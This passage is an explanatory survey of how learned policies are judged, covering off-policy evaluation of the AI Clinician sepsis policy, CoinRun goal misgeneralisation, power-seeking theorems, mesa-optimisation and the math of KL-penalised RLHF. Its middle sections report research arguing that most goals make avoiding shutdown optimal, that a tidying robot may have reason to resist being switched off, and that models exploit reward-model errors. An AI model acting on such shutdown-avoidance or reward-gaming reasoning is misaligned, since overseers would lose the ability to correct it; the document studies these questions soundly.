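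The choice of states also has a large effect. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) built similar models from the same Boston database, changing only the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. With 100 clusters, the policies from later runs agreed with the first run's policy on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Some of the disagreement may be between doses of nearly equal value, but the solver can't be the cause, because each policy was optimal for its own model.

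### From errors in the model to errors in value

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in reality. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are off by at most η, and in each state it assigns at most a share p of the probability to the wrong next states. The original lemma gives

error in value ≤ η/(1−γ) + γp/(1−γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this counts some mistakes repeatedly. Once a simulated patient has gone to the wrong state, the same patient can't go wrong for the first time again. After t steps, the model and reality still agree on at least (1−p)ᵗ of the probability. Adding up the most that the rest could cost gives the best possible bound:

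error in value ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−η)/(1−γ(1−p))

When γ = 0.99, the rewards are correct and p = 1%, the original bound is 99 out of a possible 100, and the tighter bound is about 50. As with misstated rewards, the model's optimal policy can fall short of the true optimum by up to twice the bound.

The AI Clinician's rewards come only at the end of a stay, but the same reasoning applies. Over 14 steps, a model error of 1% per step can misplace up to 13% of the probability. If that 13% of patients all survive in the model but die in reality, the estimated value is wrong by 26 points, almost as much as the AI Clinician's reported advantage of 27.6. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. But with about ten records for each combination of state and action, many errors will be much larger than 1%.

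*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports a check of the transition probabilities. Simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model built by counting transitions reproduces the average mortality in its own data almost automatically. The simulated share of deaths would be right even if the model put every patient in a single cluster. The check also barely tests the transition probabilities for doses that doctors rarely gave.

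### Weighting the patients who happened to match

Estimating a policy's return from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. One approach, importance weighting, relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

(probability that the new policy chooses the recorded action) / (probability that the doctors chose it)

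Suppose the records cover 20,000 patients with 10 decisions each, and doctors chose the recommended dose half the time at every step. The chance that a patient received the recommended dose all 10 times is 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰), so about 20 patients did. Each of them gets a weight of 1,024, and everyone else gets zero.

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each outcome by its weight and averages over all 20,000 patients. It is right on average if the doctors' probabilities are right, but a single estimate can fall outside the possible range. If 30 patients happen to match and all survive, the estimate is 30 × 1,024 × 100 / 20,000 = 154, although the maximum is 100. Weighted importance sampling, which Komorowski and colleagues used, divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within range but introduces a bias in small samples. The estimate still depends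 on about 20 people, so if their true mortality is 20%, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

Each further decision halves the number of matching patients. *Beyond the Return* (Huang and Jiang, 2022) explains that, in general, the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Gottesman and colleagues found that only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had received the treatment the learned policy recommended at every step. These patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. If 25 in every 3,855 patients also matched in the AI Clinician's larger test, about 500 would remain. That would be enough to estimate those patients' mortality fairly well, but patients with such short stays don't represent the others well.

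For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues set their policy to give the recommended dose 99% of the time and other doses 1%. Every patient then gets some weight, but this adds less information than it seems to, because the 20 or so full matches in the ten-step example would still have about 90% of the total weight on average (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

### Model-based, fitted and doubly robust estimates

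Another option is to run the policy in the estimated model and record its return. These estimates vary less, but they include the model's errors. Gottesman and colleagues discounted later rewards more heavily, so a value of 50 corresponded to no deaths in a stay of average length. In their model, the optimal policy had an estimated value of about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

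Fitted Q-evaluation, one of the methods in the Bellman-error comparison, estimates Q-values directly from recorded steps. It avoids multiplying ratios over a whole stay, but Huang and Jiang note that its guarantees require good coverage and a family of functions that can represent every intermediate target. They also discuss marginalised importance sampling, which weights each state and action by how much more often the new policy would reach it. This also avoids the exponential growth, but it requires estimating those weights, and no method can supply outcomes for treatments that nobody gave.

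Doubly robust methods use importance weights to correct a model's estimate. Suppose 20 of 100 similar patients received a high dose, and 15 of the 20 survived. A model predicts 90% survival on the high dose, which would be 18 of the 20. Each treated patient has a weight of 5 because one in five received the dose, so the correction is 5 × (15 − 18)/100 = −0.15, which lowers the estimate from 90% to the observed 75%. If the model had been right, the correction would have averaged zero even with wrong weights. The method therefore works if either the model or the weights are right, but it needs enough matching patients for the correction to be reliable.

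In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, a doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the doctors. An estimate that used weights without a model showed no clear advantage, which suggests that some of the apparent gain came from the model overestimating the policy's value. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), which introduced a successor called AI Clinician II, reports gains on weighted, value-based and doubly robust estimates. All three use the same records, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the gains are real. The paper also caps each patient's importance ratio at ten billion, which indicates how extreme the weights can become.

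### Causes that the records leave out

More patients would reduce the random error in all these estimates, but not the error from hidden causes. Suppose a database makes 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients look identical, while doctors at the bedside can tell them apart and give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
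| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Severe | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Total | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups but looks harmful in the totals. A policy trained on the totals would withhold it, and an evaluation based on the same totals would rate that policy favorably. Importance weights don't help, because the correct weights depend on severity, which the database doesn't record.

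In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) give the example of severely ill patients who receive fluids earlier and still do worse, because the severity of their illness affects both their treatment and their outcome. Their 2018 paper stresses that no statistical test can prove that the records include every cause that affects both, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge. They also found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, whom doctors almost always treat aggressively and who often die anyway.

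Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-authored both papers. The 2019 guidelines recommend using records mainly to refine existing practice, because the closer a policy is to what doctors already do, the more patients in the records were treated as the policy recommends.

### The dispute over giving no drugs

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the AI Clinician's own results, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that importance weighting lets a policy avoid difficult cases by disagreeing with the doctors about how to treat patients who are likely to die, because those deaths then hardly count against it.

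Komorowski and colleagues reply that the score for giving no drugs reflects only patients who received none, and those were the healthiest. They say the AI Clinician can't be benefiting in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that the AI Clinician doesn't simply withhold treatment. But in making this argument, they concede that weighting can compare policies on different groups of patients, and the argument doesn't show that patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were as ill as the rest.

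Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the method. In one example, their policy recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. Komorowski and colleagues object that the example covers a single patient and comes from a different model. Jeter and colleagues had used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs. The objection is fair, so the example is weak evidence about the AI Clinician.

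The reply also defends the recommendations as familiar because, in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. That threshold is low for evaluation, since if doctors choose the recommended dose 5% of the time, only one patient in 8,000 receives it three times in a row.

Two other disagreements concern the AI Clinician's time steps and rewards. Jeter and colleagues argue that four-hour steps are too long because blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The record may then show a vasopressor given to a patient with normal average pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it an initial compromise. Jeter and colleagues also want rewards for short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answer that treatments can improve such measurements and still worsen survival, which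 is what matters to patients.

As a second argument for their policy, the AI Clinician's developers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that this kind of comparison can mislead. On their data, a random policy and a policy of giving no drugs produced similar U-shaped graphs of mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses, with the lowest mortality where the two matched. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most of the possible recommendations were small, so the patients whose doses differed most from the recommendations were mostly very sick.

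### Lower limits on a policy's return

In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which computes a lower bound on a policy's return at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. A hospital could require this bound to be higher than the doctors' own return before trying the policy.

The limit becomes useless when the weights are large. Count survival as 1 and death as 0 in the example with 20,000 patients. Hoeffding's inequality, the general bound from the chemical-reactor tests, subtracts

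1,024 × √(ln 20 / (2 × 20,000)) ≈ 8.9

from the estimate, which puts the lower limit far below zero. Reducing the subtraction to 0.05 would take more than 600 million patients. Thomas and colleagues get tighter limits by capping very large weighted outcomes. Capping can only lower the estimate, so the lower limit remains valid. It works well if a few extreme weights cause most of the uncertainty. Here, every matching survivor has a weight of 1,024, so a cap of 100 would reduce an estimated survival rate of 80% to 8%.

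Komorowski and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded patients and measures how much the estimate varies. It usually gives narrower limits, but they acknowledge that the limits may be biased. If only 20 patients were treated as the policy recommends and all of them survived, every new sample also has no deaths, even though all 20 would survive 12% of the time if the true mortality were 10%.

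Choosing the best of 500 models adds the same risk as training networks until one passes a test. At 95% confidence, about 25 of the lower limits will be too high, and the highest is likely to be one of them. Testing the chosen policy on the separate database removes this selection effect, but the problems of hidden causes and unrepresentative matches remain. When Komorowski and colleagues varied the clustering they used to estimate the doctors' policy, the AI Clinician's lower limit was above the doctors' upper limit in only 66.4% of cases.

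### Newer studies and the missing trial

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined policies learned from a registry of 129,000 stroke patients and found that standard checks can miss confounding. Sicker patients received more aggressive treatment and had worse outcomes. The reward carried this effect of severity into the evaluation and made the learned policy look better. One result had an E-value of 18.37, meaning that a hidden cause would need an 18-fold association with both treatment and outcome to explain it away. The paper concludes that even this wasn't sufficient, because an E-value doesn't cover confounding within the reward.

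For sepsis, *ABC'S of AI* discusses OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. The study projected from the records of more than 14,000 patients that following the learned policy would multiply the odds of death by 0.81. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that would reduce mortality to about 35%, a far more believable gain than the AI Clinician's. But by the standard formula, the result has an E-value of only 1.46, so a fairly modest unrecorded difference in how sick patients were could explain the whole gain.

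No published trial seems to have used a learned sepsis policy to guide treatment and compared survival. New policies still rely on records, including the one for steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the AI Clinician's advice on doctors, but it used 24 patient scenarios and measured changes in prescribing, not survival. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

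A randomised trial would prevent hidden causes from systematically favouring either policy. It would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%. It would show whether the learned policy was better than doctors' usual care, but not how much better the optimal treatment would be.

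## CoinRun and the power-seeking theorems: from the optimum to a trained agent's behaviour

A learned sepsis policy is hard to judge because few patients in the records received the treatment it recommends. Missing data can also make it unclear what a policy has learned, even when its training score is perfect, because several policies may be optimal in the training situations and behave differently in others. The best-known example is CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. Other researchers try to predict what trained agents will do from what most optimal policies have in common.

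### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

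Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. The CoinRun agent scores poorly on a correctly stated objective, whereas the boat-race agent earned points by looping around the harbour because its stated objective was wrong.

An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

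### Why the training score couldn't reveal the goal

No training level had a coin in the middle, so "reach the coin" and "go right" required the same actions and earned the same return in every training level. An agent that followed either rule perfectly would have had an optimality gap of zero. Longer training on the same levels, or a larger network, would not have given the two rules different scores.

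If the levels with moved coins count as part of the true environment, the loss is a form of estimation error, because the training data left those levels out. Langosco and colleagues expect a learner in this position to pick up whichever rule is simpler or earns rewards more often. But that rule is hard to predict. They trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

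The two goals don't have to match exactly in training. In a third game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward.

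### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further.

Random levels make up only 2% of the training mixture. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55.5% of those levels, it misses it in the other 44.5% and loses an average of 0.02 × 0.445 × 10 = 0.09 points out of 10 over the whole mixture, or less than 1%. An agent could therefore score 99% in training while ignoring the coin. Scoring the random levels separately would make the problem obvious.

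There is no general rule for how much variety an agent needs in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

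The extra levels don't necessarily need rewards. *CoinRun* describes an algorithm called ACE that kept learning on levels with moved coins without receiving any reward there. In one situation where the standard agent got stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

### What most optimal policies have in common

CoinRun shows that a high return in training does not always determine how an agent behaves outside training. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what can be said about optimal behaviour when the reward function is unknown.

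Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three others. The agent stays forever in the outcome it reaches, and only its long-run average reward counts. If the rewards for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of them are behind the right door, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

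The theorem also covers rewards that aren't random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these put the largest reward behind the left door, and 18 put it behind the right. So even if a particular assignment favours the left door, most rearrangements of it favour the right.

Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and the first region contains a copy of the second, meaning the same pattern of options with different states. Then for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises this as a tendency for moves into the larger region to be optimal.

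Turner and colleagues prove a version for long-run average reward that requires less symmetry, because it compares only where the agent can end up. Shutdown typically leads to a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could end up in several other places, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, escaping from a nearby ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

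The optimal choice also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If γ = 0, only the next state's reward counts, so with independent and identically distributed rewards, each door in the example is equally likely to be optimal, however many outcomes lie behind it.

### Power and its exceptions

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal policy could earn from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the left door leads to a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The right door leads to a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (It is a coincidence that this equals the probability that going right is optimal.)

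In some environments, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. From the first state, the agent can reach every long-run outcome it can reach from the second and at least one more, but going there is a detour for most reward functions, so the second action is optimal with probability 2/3.

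A more basic limitation, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, while designers choose rewards deliberately. The count also depends on which outcomes are treated as different. Suppose the three outcomes behind the right door differ only in the colour of a lamp, and the designers don't care about lamps, so all three have the same reward. If the rewards for the two doors are otherwise independent draws, going right is optimal with probability 1/2. The count of 18 out of 24 includes reward functions that assign different values to different lamps, which these designers wouldn't write.

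A small optimality gap weakens the result much less. In the uniform version of the two-door example, suppose a policy's average reward is always within 0.1 of the optimum. It has to go right whenever the best outcome there is more than 0.1 better than the left one, which happens 65% of the time. It has to go left 16% of the time, and in the remaining cases it could do either. So even a policy with a noticeable gap would usually go right. But this assumes that the policy is close to optimal for the given reward when it chooses between these doors, and an agent trained elsewhere may not be.

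### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorem, later made a stronger objection to applying it to trained agents. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents whose main aim is to get reward. His argument covers methods such as PPO that don't learn a model of the world.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button affects its training, but this doesn't give it a reason to press the button, because the training never reinforced pressing it.

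One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, agents that pursue reward and agents that pursue tidiness perform equally well, so, as in CoinRun, performance in training can't distinguish the two goals.

A second reply is that some algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. Turner points out that such proofs require the learner to explore thoroughly, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. So the existence of a distant source of reward doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find it.

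In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano argues that an agent that understands the world well will do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. He says that incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes replies that an agent might learn to value the task early, while reward still matches task completion, and then avoid experiences that would change its aims. Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible if reward and task completion differ only in extreme cases, such as seizing control of the reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. For example, a robot whose trainer slightly overrates neat-looking rooms would constantly get more reward by predicting the trainer's reaction.

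Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the algorithm. *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's argument that it is for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. For example, AlphaZero explicitly searches for moves with the best predicted result. Turner also wrote that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. The model's pretraining data may already include text about rewards and training, so reinforcement learning could reinforce reasoning about reward from the start.

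High scores alone don't show whether an agent pursues reward for its own sake. A language model can exploit errors in its reward model without doing so, because training reinforces whatever answers the reward model scores too highly. Turner proposes testing this more directly by checking whether an agent, given the choice, reliably takes reward without completing the task rather than completing the task without reward.

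If Turner is right, one can't infer a trained agent's goal from its reward function. But the theorems may still apply to whatever goal the agent did learn, so it might seek power. For example, a robot that pursues tidiness can't tidy after someone switches it off, so it may have a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Procedures that can be redirected

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a similar result holds for agents that aren't optimal. A procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable input, such as a reward function, is retargetable if rearranging the input can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

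In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Two make the ghost the best outcome, and four make one of the fruits the best. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also avoids the ghost two-thirds of the time. A procedure that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

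The result depends on whether the procedure chooses among outcomes or among immediate actions. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player has five actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. For most reward settings, picking the action with the highest immediate reward would mean choosing one of the other four, and the player would die. If the procedure instead picked the best final outcome, the player would usually climb down, because staying alive gives access to more outcomes.

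To apply the theorem to training, Turner and Tadepalli have to assume that changing the reward changes where the trained agent ends up. This isn't true of every algorithm. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so a reward placed outside that room can't draw it out. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might fetch a key from the first room if keys are worth more than swords, or leave to fetch a sword if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

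CoinRun suggests that, even with good exploration, changing the reward doesn't always change what an agent learns to do. If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level instead of the coin, the rewards in every training level would have been essentially the same, and PPO would have produced much the same agent. The effect of changing the reward therefore depends on the training situations as well as the algorithm.

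### Shutdown in a new situation

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives the agent a goal in the form of a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. This learned goal could be any reward function for which the agent's training behaviour is optimal. They call the set of these functions the training-compatible goal set. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

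The agent then enters a new state where one action shuts it down. None of the states it can now reach, including the shutdown state, appeared in training. Swapping the rewards of two such states doesn't change the rewards in training, so it turns one goal compatible with training into another.

The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect another state's reward repeatedly by staying there. With γ = 0.99, reaching a state in one step and then staying there counts 100 times as much as a single visit. Shutdown is therefore optimal under a goal only if its reward is at least 100 times that state's reward. Swapping the two rewards in such a goal makes staying alive much better than shutting down.

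If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown can be turned into n different goals that favour avoiding it. Leaving aside goals with ties, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is at least 90%.

To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. The CoinRun results give reason to doubt this, because Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across several random seeds. If training picked at random, some agents should have pursued the coin and others arbitrary features of the new levels. Training evidently favours some compatible goals over others, and the theorem doesn't show whether those goals lead to shutdown.

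Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, so the agent can never gain by ending the episode early to avoid negative rewards. If every further step gave a reward of −1 and shutdown gave 0, shutdown would be optimal.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return to any state it met in training. But a robot in an unfamiliar room might be able to go back to a familiar one, and what it learned there would then affect its decision. Developers could also include shutdown in training, as Langosco and colleagues included moved coins. Training would then constrain the reward for shutting down, at least in similar circumstances. Krakovna and Kramar call for work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

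*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a related criticism of power-seeking theorems. A result that depends on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment gives only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. The paper argues that such results are more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

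### An objective inside the network

Krakovna and Kramar treat a learned goal as something that guides the agent's choices in new situations. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe one way a model could come to have such a goal. Training might produce a mesa-optimiser, a model that searches for good actions according to its own objective. They identify two problems. Training could produce such a model when nobody wanted one, and the model's objective could differ from the one used in training, which they call the inner alignment problem. They describe their work as "still only speculative", and add that a model that isn't an optimiser may not pursue any objective to a harmful extreme.

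Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent could run to the right without representing the end of the level as a goal or searching for a way to get there.

Langosco and colleagues' tests of the agent's two parts also suggest that it has no single goal. In PPO, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the return. On 950 images from CoinRun, the critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value.

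For this reason, their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation refers only to behaviour. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some reward and how well it fits a fixed set of responses to observations. On artificial paths through a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that went to the wrong place, and 7% to one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

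### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments test how the training objective and the order of training affect which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual objective, which is to maximise average return over the training levels, with minimax regret, which is to minimise the largest optimality gap on any level.

An agent that ignores the coin in a few unusual levels loses little average return, so training that stops just short of the optimum may never correct this behaviour. Minimax regret gives the loss in those levels full weight, however rare they are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret.

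In the paper's grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomised levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find a minimax policy. They also must be able to generate levels where the two goals require different behaviour. If every level they can generate has the coin at the right end, "go right" has no regret in any of them.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents trained to find objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, either in a single stage or in two stages with different target objects. The two-stage training is closer to how developers train current language models, which go through several stages with different objectives. The aim is to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones.

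Such experiments separate features that went together in training, so they can show which of the proposed goals best predicts an agent's behaviour. They can't rule out another goal that would lead to the same choices in every test. When the CoinRun agents ignored the moved coin, they could have been heading for the wall or just moving right, and only the test with a permeable wall distinguished the two. Neither of the newer studies tests whether trained agents avoid shutdown as often as Krakovna and Kramar's theorem predicts.

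## Language models trained against a reward: distance from the computed optimum and from the intended one

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding whole answers. If each answer counts as a single action, a short formula gives the optimal policy, and another gives the exact gap between it and any trained policy. Nobody can evaluate either formula for a real model, because both depend on every answer the model could give. Even a policy that matches the optimal one exactly may be far from what was intended, because the reward is often only an estimate of what people want.

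### The penalised objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a network, called the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. They then train the language model to give answers with high scores. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model and give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

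Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the same language model before this stage of training. The penalty helps the model keep what it learned earlier. For one prompt, the penalised score of a policy π is

V(π) = (average reward of π's answers) − β × KL(π, ref)

KL(π, ref) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over answers y that π gives. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

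π⋆(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. To see why this policy is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the penalised score cancels ref(y) and leaves

V(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π⋆)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only for π⋆. So π⋆ has the highest score, β log Z, and every other policy has a gap of exactly β × KL(π, π⋆).

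Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 0 and 1, the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and β = 0.5. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives weights of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum gives optimal probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45.

| Probability of the better answer | Average reward | KL from the reference | Penalised score | Gap |
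|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (reference) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.154 | 0.223 | 0.024 |
| 0.45 (optimum) | 0.45 | 0.408 | 0.247 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.751 | 0.225 | 0.022 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.303 | −0.151 | 0.398 |

The policies with 0.30 and 0.60 have almost the same gap, although one earns twice the reward of the other. The policy that always gives the better answer has the largest gap in the table.

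### Why nobody can compute the gap for a real model

If each of 100 positions in an answer can hold any of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers, and Z is a sum over all of them.

Estimating Z from a sample is unreliable, because a few rare answers can make up nearly the whole sum. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, β = 0.01, and the reference model solves a problem once in a million tries. The optimal policy solves it almost every time and has a penalised score of 0.86. A sample of 1,000 answers from the reference model has a 99.9% chance of containing no correct one. The estimate of the best possible score is then 0, and a model that never solves the problem appears to be optimal.

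A weaker check needs no sum. At the optimum, the adjusted reward

r(y) − β log(π(y)/ref(y))

is the same for every answer. For the policy with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.126 for one answer and 0.451 for the other, which proves that the policy isn't optimal. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, train models to reduce such differences within small groups of answers. They prove that if the answers come from the trained policy itself, the training loss on an unlimited sample equals the gap exactly. With small groups, however, the loss is on average at most the gap, and usually less. A low loss may only mean that the groups contained none of the good answers the model rarely gives, just as the policy in the corridor of doors looked unimprovable from the states it reached.

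### Best-of-n sampling as a comparison

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It requires no training, so it is a useful baseline. If a trained model's single answers get a lower average reward than best-of-n answers, the trained model falls short of the highest achievable reward by at least that difference.

The required n depends on the reference model's coverage, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the average number of draws needed to get an optimal answer. If 1 in 100 draws is optimal on average, 459 draws will include at least one optimal answer 99% of the time. The reward must also identify that answer correctly.

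Zhang and Zhang prove a link between this baseline and their training loss. If the average loss is zero over all possible groups of eight answers drawn from the reference model, the reward for a single answer from the trained model is at most β log 8 below that of best-of-7 from the reference model, or about 0.02 when β = 0.01. Real training doesn't reach zero loss, and the remaining loss is multiplied by a coverage factor that can make the bound much looser.

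### Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids calculating Z. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) derive DPO from the formula for the reward, r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model.

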